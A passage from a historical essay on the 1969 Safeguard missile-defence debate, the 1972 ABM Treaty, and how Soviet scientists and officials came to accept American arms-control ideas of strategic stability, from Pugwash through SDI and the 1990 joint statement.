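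Nixon said that even the heaviest defence of American cities could not prevent catastrophic losses, and that it "might look to an opponent like the prelude to an offensive strategy". The arms controllers had argued this for years. But Nixon used their concern for secure retaliation to defend Safeguard, which was supposed to make a Soviet first strike less attractive by protecting Minuteman missiles.

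This split the people who had developed the idea. Albert Wohlstetter, whose studies of bomber bases had started it, became the most active defender of Safeguard outside the government. He worked with Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, and Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence. Their opponents included the physicist Hans Bethe, York, every former presidential science adviser, and George Rathjens, a former chief scientist of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. The idea they shared had given a clear answer on a large defence of cities, but not on defending silos.

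The administration was divided too. In early March, Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told Nixon that two groups supported the plan for opposite reasons. One wanted to protect American missiles and thought a larger defence of cities would cause an arms race and instability. The other saw the plan as the first step towards a large defence against the Soviet Union. Nixon liked the idea of protecting the population, while Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, cared more about defending the Minuteman missiles.

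On 10 March Nixon's adviser Bryce Harlow estimated that the Senate would reject even the modified plan by 58 votes to 42. Congress had usually relied on the Pentagon's own experts to explain weapons, but outside scientists had begun to testify on 6 March, and many of them were critical. The White House looked for scientists who would speak in favour of the plan. Spinardi found a memo, with a title describing the people listed as scientists with unbiased views, in which Kissinger sent Harlow additional names of people "who probably favor the ABM".

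Nixon lobbied senators himself and gave a televised address, which he later credited with turning the vote. On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on whether to stop Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew voted to keep it.

### How many Minuteman would survive

The most technical quarrel of that summer was about how many Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet first strike in the mid-1970s. Rathjens estimated that a quarter or more would survive, while Wohlstetter and the Pentagon's spokesmen estimated about 5 per cent. The administration assumed that the Soviet Union would by then have 420 large SS-9 missiles, each carrying three independently aimed five-megaton warheads, for a total of 1,260 warheads against 1,000 silos.

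Simple arithmetic can produce both answers from this force. Suppose that 80 per cent of the attacker's missiles work. If Soviet commanders cannot replace the failures, they can aim one warhead at each of 740 silos and two at each of the other 260, and some silos will receive no working warhead. If they can see which missiles have failed and send others to the same targets, they can deliver about one working warhead to every silo. The table shows how many of the missiles in the silos survive in each case. Its figures for reliability and accuracy are illustrative and come from neither man.

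| Chance that a working warhead destroys its silo | Survivors if the attacker replaces failures | Survivors if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 (5%) | 193 (19%) |
| 87% | 129 (13%) | 249 (25%) |

The crucial assumption became reprogramming, the technique of firing new missiles to replace those that failed. Wohlstetter raised it in testimony in April 1969, and the Pentagon's research chief, John Foster, adopted it in May. Rathjens and his allies doubted that any government would stake its survival on detecting failures, including failures in flight, and firing replacements in time. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told the Senate Armed Services Committee that, apart from reprogramming, the rival calculations differed only on the accuracy of Soviet warheads, the strength of the silos and how Soviet commanders would choose targets.

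The two sides also disagreed about whether an attack could catch American bombers and missiles together. Missiles from Soviet submarines near the coast could reach bomber bases quickly, but the explosions would warn the Minuteman crews before the slower SS-9s arrived. Supporters of Safeguard replied that the submarines could also explode warheads above the silos to keep Minuteman from launching, a tactic called pin-down. Opponents answered that a president could launch the missiles through the explosions and accept some losses.

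Rathjens thought all this mattered less than whether Safeguard would help. He told the senators that Minuteman would become vulnerable sometime in the 1970s, but that Safeguard would then add very little to its chances of surviving an attack. The system relied on a few large radars, originally chosen to defend cities, and Soviet warheads could destroy them first.

Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the White House, later made the same point in general terms. If the Soviet Union had few enough warheads, enough Minuteman missiles would survive without Safeguard, and if it had too many, they would overwhelm Safeguard. If the gap between these levels was only 10 per cent or so, the Soviet Union would have had to build almost exactly the right number of warheads for Safeguard to be useful.

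Documents from the Nixon archives largely support the opponents on whether Safeguard could protect Minuteman missiles. On 5 March 1969, before Nixon announced the system, Kissinger told him that the administration could claim to defend Minuteman only against very limited attacks. A Pentagon review later that year found that with four sites, 200 to 300 Minuteman might survive an attack by 1,000 to 1,400 Soviet warheads, but that 2,000 warheads would overwhelm the defence. One Army analysis found that the first two sites would save about 20 missiles in an all-out attack. In April 1970 Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, warned that Safeguard would meet its specifications but do very little to achieve its military purpose.

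### The Operations Research Society's verdict

In November 1969 Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America, whose members applied mathematics to military and industrial decisions, to investigate his opponents' professional conduct. He belonged to the society, but Rathjens and his colleagues did not, and they declined to take part. The society appointed a committee of six anyway and devoted the whole September 1971 issue of its journal to the committee's report. The committee condemned the work of Rathjens, Wiesner, the physicist Steven Weinberg and the writer Ralph Lapp, and approved of Wohlstetter's.

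Much of the case against Rathjens concerned how he had reached 25 per cent. He had told the Senate that he used a Pentagon chart and some data released in 1967, but the committee found that his description did not support the figure. He had also criticised Wohlstetter for assuming that the Soviet Union could replace every failed missile, when Wohlstetter had allowed for 15 per cent of failures that it could not replace. Rathjens admitted that mistake. The analyst Howard Margolis, who had written a long study of the debate in 1969, agreed that Rathjens had at first made Minuteman seem safer than it was, but noted that he had publicly backed away from this two months before the Senate vote.

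Margolis nevertheless called the report biased. He wrote that the chart Rathjens might have misread had no effect on the estimate Rathjens gave the Senate. *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), a newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists, sets out the objections at greatest length. The federation had a stake in the matter, since its chairman, the physicist Marvin Goldberger, had opposed Safeguard. Goldberger and four other opponents complained that the committee had ignored whether Safeguard would work and had assumed that reprogramming and pin-down were practical.

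They also objected to the procedure. One committee member, Howard Berger, had worked on strategic weapons at the Pentagon during the debate, and Rathjens had earlier removed him from a post at another institute. Five of the society's thirteen officers and council members opposed releasing the report and argued in a minority statement that a professional society should not judge individuals when it could not compel evidence and had no ground rules. Philip Morse, the society's first president, threatened to leave it.

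Some people outside the quarrel valued the report. Davis (1973) called its analysis of the conflicting estimates highly instructive. Donald Rumsfeld, then a counsellor to Nixon, congratulated the society's president, Robert Machol, and predicted that experts would argue more carefully before Congress.

### Shared equations, different assumptions

Wohlstetter and Rathjens would nearly have passed Haas's check for matching variables and equations. They both wanted American forces to survive a first strike, believed that vulnerable forces could invite one, and used similar arithmetic. But they had no agreed way to choose among assumptions about the weapons the Soviets would have six years later. Some of the relevant intelligence was secret, and no experiment could show what a Soviet general would dare to do.

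By December 1971, nobody had confirmed a Soviet test of the independently aimed warheads that the administration had expected on the SS-9, and Rathjens raised his estimate of how many Minuteman missiles would survive an attack. Wohlstetter could reply that the threat was real but late, since the Soviet Union tested and deployed such warheads a few years afterwards. The delay still mattered, because the administration had argued that construction had to start at once to meet a threat it expected by the mid-1970s.

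Rebecca Slayton's *Arguments that Count* (2013) offers another explanation of why the debate centred on these numbers. She argues that experts are persuasive when their field has a "disciplinary repertoire", a set of accepted rules and quantitative methods for turning judgements into authoritative calculations. Physicists could calculate what a blast would do to a silo or how a decoy would fall, but computer specialists had no comparable method for showing that a very large program would probably fail in its first real use.

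Safeguard's computers would have had to track an attack and direct interceptors within minutes, in conditions that nobody could reproduce in a test. In 1969 some computer specialists publicly opposed Safeguard on these grounds, and the psychologist and computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider wrote about the unreliability of large software projects for an anti-ABM book that Wiesner co-edited. Slayton finds that such arguments carried less weight than the physicists', although they were central to whether the system would work. On her account, the experts' shared ways of testing claims influenced which dangers senators heard most about and which answers they believed.

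### From Safeguard to the treaty

The Senate vote allowed construction to begin, but the opponents had made any expansion difficult. American and Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons opened in Helsinki in November 1969. In April 1970 the American delegation offered to limit each country to one defensive site around its capital. The Soviet Union, which already had one around Moscow, promptly accepted. The United States had no site in Washington, and the Senate would not pay for one. In January 1971 Kissinger complained that the administration was "justifying a missile defense which won't work" while negotiating for another it did not want.

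Nixon's negotiators then proposed that the Soviet Union keep its Moscow site and the United States keep four Safeguard sites, which Soviet officials called manifestly inequitable. Eventually the Soviet side suggested one site of each kind for both countries, and on 26 May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty on that basis. Its main terms were:

- Neither country could build a defence of its whole territory or a base for one.
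- Each could have one site around its capital and one at a field of intercontinental missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each.
- Neither could develop, test or deploy sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based systems.
- Neither could give anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop ballistic missiles, and new early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards.
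- Each would verify the treaty with its own satellites and other technical means, and neither would interfere with the other's.

The treaty had no end date, but either country could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. An accompanying Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers on both sides for five years. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2. In 1974 the two governments reduced the allowance to one site each. The Americans kept the one in North Dakota. In the autumn of 1975, within days of the site becoming fully operational, the House of Representatives voted to shut it down.

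### Whether the experts' ideas were necessary

Adler argues that the two governments would not have made the treaty without the arms controllers' ideas. According to Cameron's history, however, Nixon, unlike Kennedy and Johnson, privately valued American superiority, and he gave it up largely because Congress and the public, tired of the war in Vietnam, would no longer support it. If so, the theory behind the treaty had not persuaded the president who signed it.

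In May 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that a complete ban on ABMs was probably not in the American interest. Nixon wanted a defence against China and kept pressing for it after the Pentagon had lost interest. In his memoirs he wrote that he had wanted Safeguard as a bargaining chip, and Wiesner recalled Nixon telling him so in 1969. Spinardi doubts that this was the whole reason, because Nixon insisted on the part of the system that Congress liked least, which he had little reason to do if he wanted only a bargaining chip. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, notes that Kissinger did not originally intend the ABM Treaty's sharp limits.

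Congress, too, could act without adopting the whole theory. Harlow counted 58 senators against Safeguard four days after the first outside scientist testified, so the hearings cannot have caused most of the opposition. Local protests, cost and Vietnam all contributed to it. The scientists had been making their case since at least 1964, and some senators had surely absorbed it, but nobody can say how many votes it changed. Even a few would have mattered, because the Senate divided 50 to 50.

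The domestic explanation accounts well for Nixon's willingness to trade Safeguard away. It does less to explain why the two governments were bargaining over defences at all, since an ordinary negotiator might have left each side free to protect itself. The United States had raised the subject under Johnson, when McNamara pressed Kosygin to accept limits because he believed defences would drive the arms race. The arms controllers' reasoning also survived the change of president. Nixon's official criteria for American strategic forces, as Laird described them in 1971, included giving the Soviet Union no incentive to strike first in a crisis. But they also included a defence against China, which the United States gave up in the treaty.

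The treaty's terms support Adler more strongly than the negotiators' private opinions do. If the treaty had only recorded what Congress refused to fund, a limit on the number of sites would have been enough. It also restricted radars, mobile systems and upgraded anti-aircraft missiles, and these restrictions make most sense if a nationwide defence on either side is dangerous and the other side needs years of warning before one appears. Cameron himself writes that the 1972 agreements fitted Schelling's idea of arms control well.

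But some officials wanted the same restrictions for a different reason. The Pentagon worried that the Soviet Union would convert its thousands of anti-aircraft missiles into a missile defence while Congress kept the American programme small. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that the treaty succeeded because it served disarmament, stability and national advantage at once. Adler's claim is therefore more convincing as an explanation of the treaty's terms than of why there was a treaty. Nixon might have accepted some limit on missile defence without the arms controllers, but he would have had little reason to accept a near-total and permanent one. Soviet leaders, who had defended ABMs in 1967, also had to be persuaded.

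## Soviet scientists and the American idea of stability, 1958–1990

Soviet officials distrusted the arms controllers' programme from the start, partly because the Russian *kontrol* means checking or inspection. In translation, "arms control" suggested that foreigners would inspect Soviet weapons while no country gave any up. In September 1961 Valerian Zorin, a deputy foreign minister, wrote to the American negotiator John McCloy that his government wanted control over disarmament but firmly opposed control over armaments, which it considered legalised espionage.

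Schelling had warned that inspection could help an attacker, so he would have understood the Soviet objection to it. In 1961 the Soviet Union had only a handful of launchers for intercontinental missiles, and American uncertainty about their number and location helped protect them. The Soviet delegates who steered the 1958 Geneva conference away from inspection were protecting a real military secret.

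### Scientists with permission to travel

The Pugwash conferences were one of the few places where Soviet and American experts could discuss such questions. They began after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein appealed to scientists to help end the arms race (American Physical Society, 1996), and are named after the Nova Scotia village where 22 scientists first met in July 1957.

Soviet scientists needed official approval to attend Pugwash meetings. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) cites a letter of January 1960 in which the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences asked the party's Central Committee to let a delegation go to one. The delegates were also unusually well connected. Joseph Rotblat, the movement's first secretary general, said in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash)* (1994) that the Academy was very powerful and partly responsible for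 military work. Aleksandr Topchiev, a vice-president of the Academy, led the first Soviet delegation, and another vice-president, Mikhail Millionshchikov, later took over. Soviet scientists could say less in public than American ones, but they probably had a better chance of passing on what they heard to policymakers.

The Pugwash movement claimed an early success. In 1962 Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, proposed at the United Nations that each superpower keep a small number of missiles as a "nuclear umbrella" while the world disarmed. Earlier Soviet plans had called for getting rid of such missiles at an early stage. Pugwash (1964) wrote in its newsletter that there was "little doubt" its discussions had inspired the proposal. Pugwash had an obvious interest in saying so, but the proposal did bring the official Soviet position closer to the arms controllers' idea of deterrence.

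### The proposal of 1964

In January 1964 William Foster, of the American disarmament agency, and Robert McNamara suggested to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that both countries give up missile defences. Later that month Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer who had recently directed the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, made the same case at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. He and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann had written a paper setting out the arms controllers' arguments against missile defences.

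According to a story often told about the conference, the Soviet delegates thought the interpreter had made a mistake, because nobody would propose a ban on defence. Millionshchikov gave a more sober account in December 1967, when he told Ruina and other Americans that the Soviet side had opposed the proposal and "had not even thought it necessary to analyze it". The delegates had assumed that no government could limit defences without also limiting offensive weapons. He added that they could not have put such a ban to the Soviet public, or even to themselves, because they remembered the destruction of the Second World War too well.

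Some officials did analyse it. Kirill Novikov, who headed the foreign ministry's division for international organisations, told a younger diplomat, Roland Timerbaev, to collect every American approach on the subject, including those made to Pugwash scholars. Timerbaev (2023) recalls in *On Libya Antimissile defense* that he brought the file to Gromyko in late 1965 or early 1966. Gromyko signed a note asking the party leadership to order a full study, but crossed out the three-month deadline.

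Aleksandr Shchukin, a leading advocate of the Soviet ABM programme, then summoned Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times and asked him sarcastically how anyone could forbid defence. In March 1966 the leadership nevertheless told Dobrynin to sound out the Americans about limiting defensive and offensive weapons together. Foster was unenthusiastic about combining the two.

Timerbaev writes that Novikov already held much the same view of missile defence as the American arms controllers. He published this some forty years later, when most arms-control diplomats shared that view, so he may have remembered Novikov's position as clearer than it was. Even so, the dates show that part of the Soviet government was working on the question before McNamara raised it with Kosygin.

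### Glassboro

Kosygin publicly defended missile defences in London in February 1967, saying that they save lives. In June he met President Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, where McNamara explained to him over lunch why missile defences were destabilising. The National Security Archive describes Kosygin as bemused.

Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* summarised the exchanges eight months later, when officials in Washington were discussing what Kosygin had agreed to. Kosygin said that offensive weapons, developed "beyond reason", caused much more of the tension in the world than ABMs did. He would discuss limits only if they covered both offensive weapons and ABMs. McNamara and Johnson replied more than once that they meant both, but Kosygin kept criticising a proposal to limit defences alone.

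Kosygin also objected to McNamara's economics. The comparison between the cost of defence and the cost of defeating it had impressed Pentagon analysts, but Kosygin called it a commercial approach and said he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had said offensive weapons were cheaper. To him, it sounded like choosing a weapon over a shield to save money. The calculation mattered only to someone who already accepted that the two sides would keep responding to each other.

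Kosygin said he saw no real possibility of talks while the war in Vietnam went on and the Middle East remained unsettled. Johnson asked repeatedly when and where McNamara could meet Soviet experts, but Kosygin gave neither a date nor a place.

In August Dobrynin told an American official that McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin in private, because the large audience had inhibited him. He also said that the issue had caused a long debate inside the Soviet government, and that opponents of an agreement could raise technical arguments that a diplomat could not answer. Timerbaev had been in that position with Shchukin. The foreign ministry needed Soviet scientists who could dispute the weapons designers' claims.

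### Sakharov's letter

One such scientist, Andrei Sakharov, had worked in the weapons programme since 1948 and made key contributions to the Soviet hydrogen bomb. In July 1967, a month after Glassboro, he wrote to the party leadership urging it to accept the American proposal for a moratorium on missile defence. According to the Sakharov Foundation's *Sakharov's Advice on ABM Defense*, he argued that a moratorium would benefit both countries and suggested a possible exception for limited defences. He also asked to discuss the subject in the Soviet press, but the authorities refused.

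Sakharov had not belonged to the Pugwash circle. He could judge from his own work that a national defence would fail because an attacker could easily defeat the interceptors. But the proposal he asked his government to accept was American, and the arms controllers had by then been promoting it for more than three years.

Andrei Sakharov made his argument against missile defence public in 1968, in an essay on peace and intellectual freedom that circulated in typed copies and reached the *New York Times*. The essay cited an article on the subject that Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin had just published in *Scientific American*. The authorities barred Sakharov from weapons work, so he lost his official access just as the leadership was moving towards his view.

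### Three days in Moscow

The most detailed record of the American idea of stability reaching Soviet scientists comes from a meeting at the House of Scientists in Moscow on 28–30 December 1967. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, ran a small study group under the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that had been trying since 1964 to hold regular talks with Soviet colleagues. In October 1967 Millionshchikov invited the group to Moscow. According to *Soviets Invite US Scientists to Arms Control Meeting* (1967), an American intelligence report, he particularly wanted to discuss the ABM race. Doty sent him a list of questions in advance (Doty 1967).

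Doty brought Ruina, Jerome Wiesner, George Rathjens, the chemist Franklin Long, and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor. Millionshchikov's side included Shchukin; Lev Artsimovich, who led Soviet research on nuclear fusion; the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa; the historian Vladimir Khvostov; and Georgy Arbatov, who directed a new institute for the study of the United States.

According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, Doty opened with the arms controllers' theory. He said that general disarmament had not been a useful goal for dealing with the arms race, and that mutual deterrence was unpleasant but had worked. He feared that missile defences and MIRVs would undermine deterrence by leading each government to suspect the other of planning to attack.

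The Americans were arguing against their own government's policy, because McNamara had announced the Sentinel missile defence system three months earlier. Wiesner told the Soviet scientists that he and Ruina had given Washington the same advice. Ruina added that Moscow's system made it harder for American opponents of missile defence to explain why the United States should do without one. This gave the Soviet participants a practical reason to want limits, since a decision in Moscow might affect the debate in Washington.

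The Soviet scientists questioned the theory. Shchukin asked whether the Americans really believed that missile defence had led to MIRVs, and said that he disagreed. Rathjens answered that this was already happening in the American programme. Anatoly Blagonravov, a rocketry specialist, argued that engineers would go on improving the range, accuracy, power and reliability of missiles whether or not the other side had a defence, though he conceded that a defence might affect their numbers. Later events gave his argument some support, since the United States went on deploying MIRVs after the 1972 treaty had removed the defences they were supposed to penetrate.

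Kapitsa found a weakness in the American position when he asked why Americans objected to Soviet missiles on mobile launchers after praising Polaris submarines for years as a safe second-strike force. Rathjens replied that submarines were large and could be counted while they were being built. Wiesner said that if a factory turned out mobile missiles like sausages, no one would know how many there were. Their answer was consistent with wanting limits that each side could check, but it also favoured the kind of weapon in which the United States was ahead.

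The participants discussed at length what they called thin defences, systems too small to stop a major attack. Wiesner, who had once imagined an umbrella of 100 to 200 missiles on each side, explained that even a small defence would be very unsettling at that level. A system that stopped 100 warheads would cancel half of a retaliatory force of 200, but only a twentieth of a force of 2,000. Shchukin replied that a defence with no effect on the balance would be a useless "cobweb", while one aimed at other countries, such as China, would always be ambiguous. He did not accept the Americans' reasoning, but he came close to their conclusion that a small system was either pointless or suspicious.

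The table compares some of the positions in Moscow with what the two governments agreed in 1972.

| Question | Americans in December 1967 | Soviet participants | Outcome in 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should limits cover defences alone? | No, although Ruina had proposed this in 1964 | Both must be limited together | A treaty on defences and an interim agreement on offensive missiles |
| Must inspectors come first? | No, early limits could do without them | Khvostov agreed that inspection should come later | Each side used its own satellites |
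| May each side keep a small defence? | Perhaps, if it stays thin | Millionshchikov wanted to discuss how to keep it thin; Shchukin doubted that it was useful | Two small sites each |
| Do defences cause MIRVs? | Yes | Shchukin and Blagonravov disagreed | No limit on warheads per missile |

The Soviet scientists borrowed the idea that governments could negotiate about defence, an idea Shchukin had ridiculed in 1966. Their proposed agenda for the meeting included reducing ABM systems and keeping them thin. Arbatov quickly took up the American language of action and reaction, and the next day applied it to the danger that the war in Vietnam would spread.

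The Americans, in turn, accepted the Soviet view that offence and defence belonged in the same negotiation, and Khvostov, Shchukin and Millionshchikov all welcomed this as a change since 1964. The Americans also agreed to postpone inspection, which removed the old Soviet objection to *kontrol*. Satellites could count launchers, so the Soviet Union did not have to admit inspectors.

### Why Moscow changed its mind

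When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons on 1 July 1968, they also announced that they would negotiate on both offensive weapons and missile defences. They did so although the war in Vietnam, which Kosygin had named as the obstacle a year earlier, had worsened. The talks did not begin until November 1969, mainly because Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968.

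An American broadcast script from that summer, *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), attributes the change to the growth of Soviet forces in its title, but to McNamara and his San Francisco speech in its text. Scholars have debated these two explanations ever since.

The case for parity rests on the timing. American estimates put the number of Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles at about 250 in the middle of 1966 and about 900 in September 1968, when the United States had 1,054. A freeze in 1966 would have left the Soviet Union far behind, but by 1968 it could negotiate as an equal. This supports Weber's explanation, which is based on the superpowers' position. Parity explains why the Soviet leaders were ready to talk about missiles, but it doesn't explain as well why they gave up most of their missile defences, since two equally armed countries could both have built them.

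Cost and technical failure fill part of that gap. The Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow, but Timerbaev writes that American missiles with several warheads could easily have overcome it, and that completing a national system would have wasted billions of roubles. *The Big Five* (1995), by Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, who had worked in the Soviet arms-control bureaucracy, describes the agencies that prepared Soviet positions: the defence and foreign ministries, the KGB, the Military-Industrial Commission and the Central Committee. On this view, officials who knew how poorly their own technology worked, and feared that the Americans would do better, had good reason to want a treaty even if they believed no theory of stability.

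That explanation is the hardest for Adler to answer, because it accounts for both the treaty and the change of policy. It also fits how quickly Moscow accepted the American offer of one site around each capital in 1970. But engineers can know that a weapon works badly without knowing how the other side will respond to it. In a 1983 letter to their American colleagues, quoted in Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, Soviet scientists recalled that American physicists had helped to convince senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that defences would be futile and would start an arms race. Soviet engineers could learn from their own tests that defences were futile, but the prediction of a race was the arms controllers' idea, and Shchukin and Blagonravov were still resisting much of it at the end of 1967.

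Most of the evidence that scientists persuaded the Soviet government to accept the American idea of stability comes from scientists. The American physicist Frank von Hippel, who took part in later exchanges, writes that Artsimovich and Millionshchikov helped to persuade their government (von Hippel, in *Arms control physics*). In 1967 Millionshchikov was modest about his influence, telling the Americans that a leader to whom he took such proposals would examine him like a student. In December of that year another Soviet participant, Aleksandr Vinogradov, complained that governments had not carried out a single Pugwash proposal. But in September 1972, reviewing fifteen years of the movement for the Academy, Millionshchikov listed the ABM Treaty and five other agreements among its results.

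Shchukin's role is better evidence than these claims. He joined the Soviet delegation to the talks that began in 1969 and discussed the technical details of the ABM Treaty with Paul Nitze, who represented the Pentagon. His superiors had presumably decided by then that they wanted an agreement, for reasons that included parity and the weakness of their own ABM system. But Shchukin had spent three days hearing the American case and objecting to it, and he knew which limits the Americans would care about. The experts probably influenced the Soviet side most in what the government negotiated about and how its negotiators understood American proposals.

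### What the officers said

It is harder to show that the American idea of stability had persuaded the Soviet military. In the early 1990s John Hines and two colleagues interviewed former Soviet officers, officials and weapons designers for the Pentagon, and published the results as *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995). The officers said the General Staff had expected a nuclear war to be a catastrophe and wanted to avoid one. But they did not think it was good for both countries to be vulnerable. They had wanted superiority where they could get it, and had planned at various times to strike first if an American attack seemed certain, or to launch while American missiles were still in the air.

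General Andrian Danilevich told the interviewers about an exercise in 1972, the year of the treaty. The General Staff showed the Soviet leaders what an American first strike would do to their country, and Leonid Brezhnev then had to press a button to launch three missiles with dummy warheads. He turned pale, his hand shook, and he asked the defence minister more than once whether the exercise was safe.

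Such interviews have limits, because the officers were speaking to former enemies after their own state had collapsed, and some may have wanted to seem reasonable. But without their account, it is hard to explain why the Soviet armed forces kept preparing for nuclear war when Soviet leaders feared it enough to limit defences by treaty.

Adler distinguishes between governments that cooperate because they share a goal and governments that cooperate only because they want to avoid the same disaster. The second kind are like two ships meeting in a narrow channel, which need only agree on how to pass each other, wherever each is going. Such cooperation can last, but it ends when the danger seems to be over.

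Strategic stability required each side's missiles to be safe from attack, but after 1972 the Soviet government deployed large, accurate missiles with several warheads that threatened American silos. In 1983 an American satellite found a new early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, although the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required such radars to be on the country's edge. Eduard Shevardnadze, then foreign minister, admitted in 1989 that the radar was a violation. The United States also kept developing weapons that threatened silos, so both governments are better described as trying to avoid a shared disaster than as sharing the goal of stability.

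This does not show that the Soviet elite was fully converted, but Adler does not need to show that. He offers his account as an alternative to structural realism, the theory that states respond mainly to the distribution of power among them. A realist can easily explain why two governments would avoid a disaster that both can see, but here the governments first had to be persuaded that a defensive weapon could contribute to one. Kosygin did not see this in June 1967, and the treaty his government signed five years later depends on that idea.

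### The argument against Star Wars

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme meant to make ballistic missiles "impotent and obsolete". According to *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* (von Hippel, 2017), people in Moscow saw in it the danger that American arms controllers had seen in the 1960s, that a country could strike first and use a shield against whatever weapons survived.

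In 1983 the Committee of Soviet Scientists for the Defence of Peace Against the Nuclear Threat used the American argument against Washington, asking in a letter whether American scientists had changed their minds about missile defence. The Federation of American Scientists had refused to receive most Soviet embassy staff after Moscow denied a visa in 1980 to its director, Jeremy Stone, who wanted to protest against Sakharov's exile to Gorky. The federation answered the letter anyway and sent a delegation that November.

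Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Academy, led the committee. Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet Space Research Institute, and Andrei Kokoshin, a deputy director of Arbatov's institute, worked with him on a study of how the Soviet Union could respond. The American programme was then concentrating on lasers in orbit that would burn holes in Soviet missiles as they climbed out of the atmosphere. Each satellite would be within range of the launch sites for only part of its orbit, so the United States would need many satellites for every one in range. The Soviet Union could build missiles that finished burning sooner, add decoys, or attack the satellites. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985, adopted the study's conclusion and said that a counter-system would cost a tenth of what the Americans spent.

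The study did not change Gorbachev's negotiating position at first. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Reagan failed to agree on large cuts because Gorbachev insisted that Reagan keep SDI within the ABM Treaty for ten years. Since Gorbachev's advisers thought SDI could be defeated cheaply, he had less reason to give up those cuts to stop it.

In February 1987, after Gorbachev had allowed him to return from Gorky, Sakharov spoke at a scientists' forum in Moscow that Velikhov and von Hippel had organised. TIME's *Of Arms and Reforms* reported that he was deeply sceptical of SDI but opposed making arms cuts depend on its abandonment. Some Soviet strategists at the forum criticised him heavily. Twenty years earlier he had asked the Soviet leadership to accept a limit on missile defences, and now he advised it to stop insisting on one. Both positions rested on his belief that such defences could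 not protect a country.

About two weeks after the forum, on 26 February, the Politburo decided to treat medium-range missiles in Europe as a separate issue from SDI. Gorbachev wrote that the forum had impressed him. Von Hippel, who attended the forum and admired Sakharov, also mentions a memo that Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent Gorbachev the day before the decision. It argued for the same step, mainly on the basis of public opinion in Europe and the United States. The scientists probably made the decision easier to defend, but Gorbachev had political reasons to make it even without them.

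The scientists also reached Gorbachev in a way they had not intended. A few days before the forum, Stone and von Hippel visited Sakharov in his flat, and the KGB recorded them. Gorbachev received the transcript, and somebody underlined von Hippel's remark that the Soviet Union was about five years behind the United States in reducing the weight of its warheads.

Gorbachev and Reagan signed the resulting treaty in December 1987, and it eliminated about 2,700 missiles. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista uses episodes like this to challenge the view that Reagan's policies alone ended the Cold War. His method is closer than Adler's single case to the comparison Haas wanted, because he looks at several issues and several Soviet leaders and asks whether policy became more moderate where foreign contacts were active and a political opening existed.

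In his 1995 article, he also explains why scientists could matter so much in an authoritarian state. Few people had access to the leader, but if scientists persuaded him, he could impose their policy. After 1989, as Soviet politics opened up, the same advocates could speak more freely but found it harder to get their policies carried out.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Velikhov's circle also helped weaken Soviet resistance to inspection. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but American officials had long argued that they could not verify a complete ban. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy to place seismometers near each country's main test site. By July American seismologists were recording ground vibrations in Kazakhstan, within a few hundred kilometres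 of the Soviet test site.

A private group had obtained what Soviet governments had generally refused to give American ones. The measurements would help scientists distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and experts on both sides could examine the same recordings. This was a much better test of validity than theorists of nuclear war had. The project did not persuade Reagan to stop testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987. But von Hippel thinks that the Soviet moratorium impressed Democrats in Congress, who forced an end to American testing in 1992. The 1987 missile treaty allowed American inspectors into Soviet missile bases, the kind of *kontrol* that Zorin had rejected in 1961, although this time the weapons were being destroyed.

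### The 1990 statement and the end of the treaties

On 1 June 1990, in Washington, Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush issued a joint statement on strategic stability. They called for future agreements that would make nuclear forces more likely to survive an attack, "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike", and maintain an appropriate relationship between offence and defence. The two governments would also try to put fewer warheads on each missile. The goals on survival and first strikes matched what Wohlstetter and Schelling had argued. The link between offence and defence was the condition Soviet officials had set in 1966 and the American scientists had accepted in Moscow the following year.

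The two militaries kept aiming at each other's weapons despite the shared definition of stability. When von Hippel told Sakharov in 1987 that both countries should give up counterforce, Sakharov replied that it would be virtually impossible to persuade their military leaders. Thirty years later, von Hippel wrote that the number of warheads on the two countries' long-range missiles had fallen by a factor of about five, but each missile force was still the other's main target.

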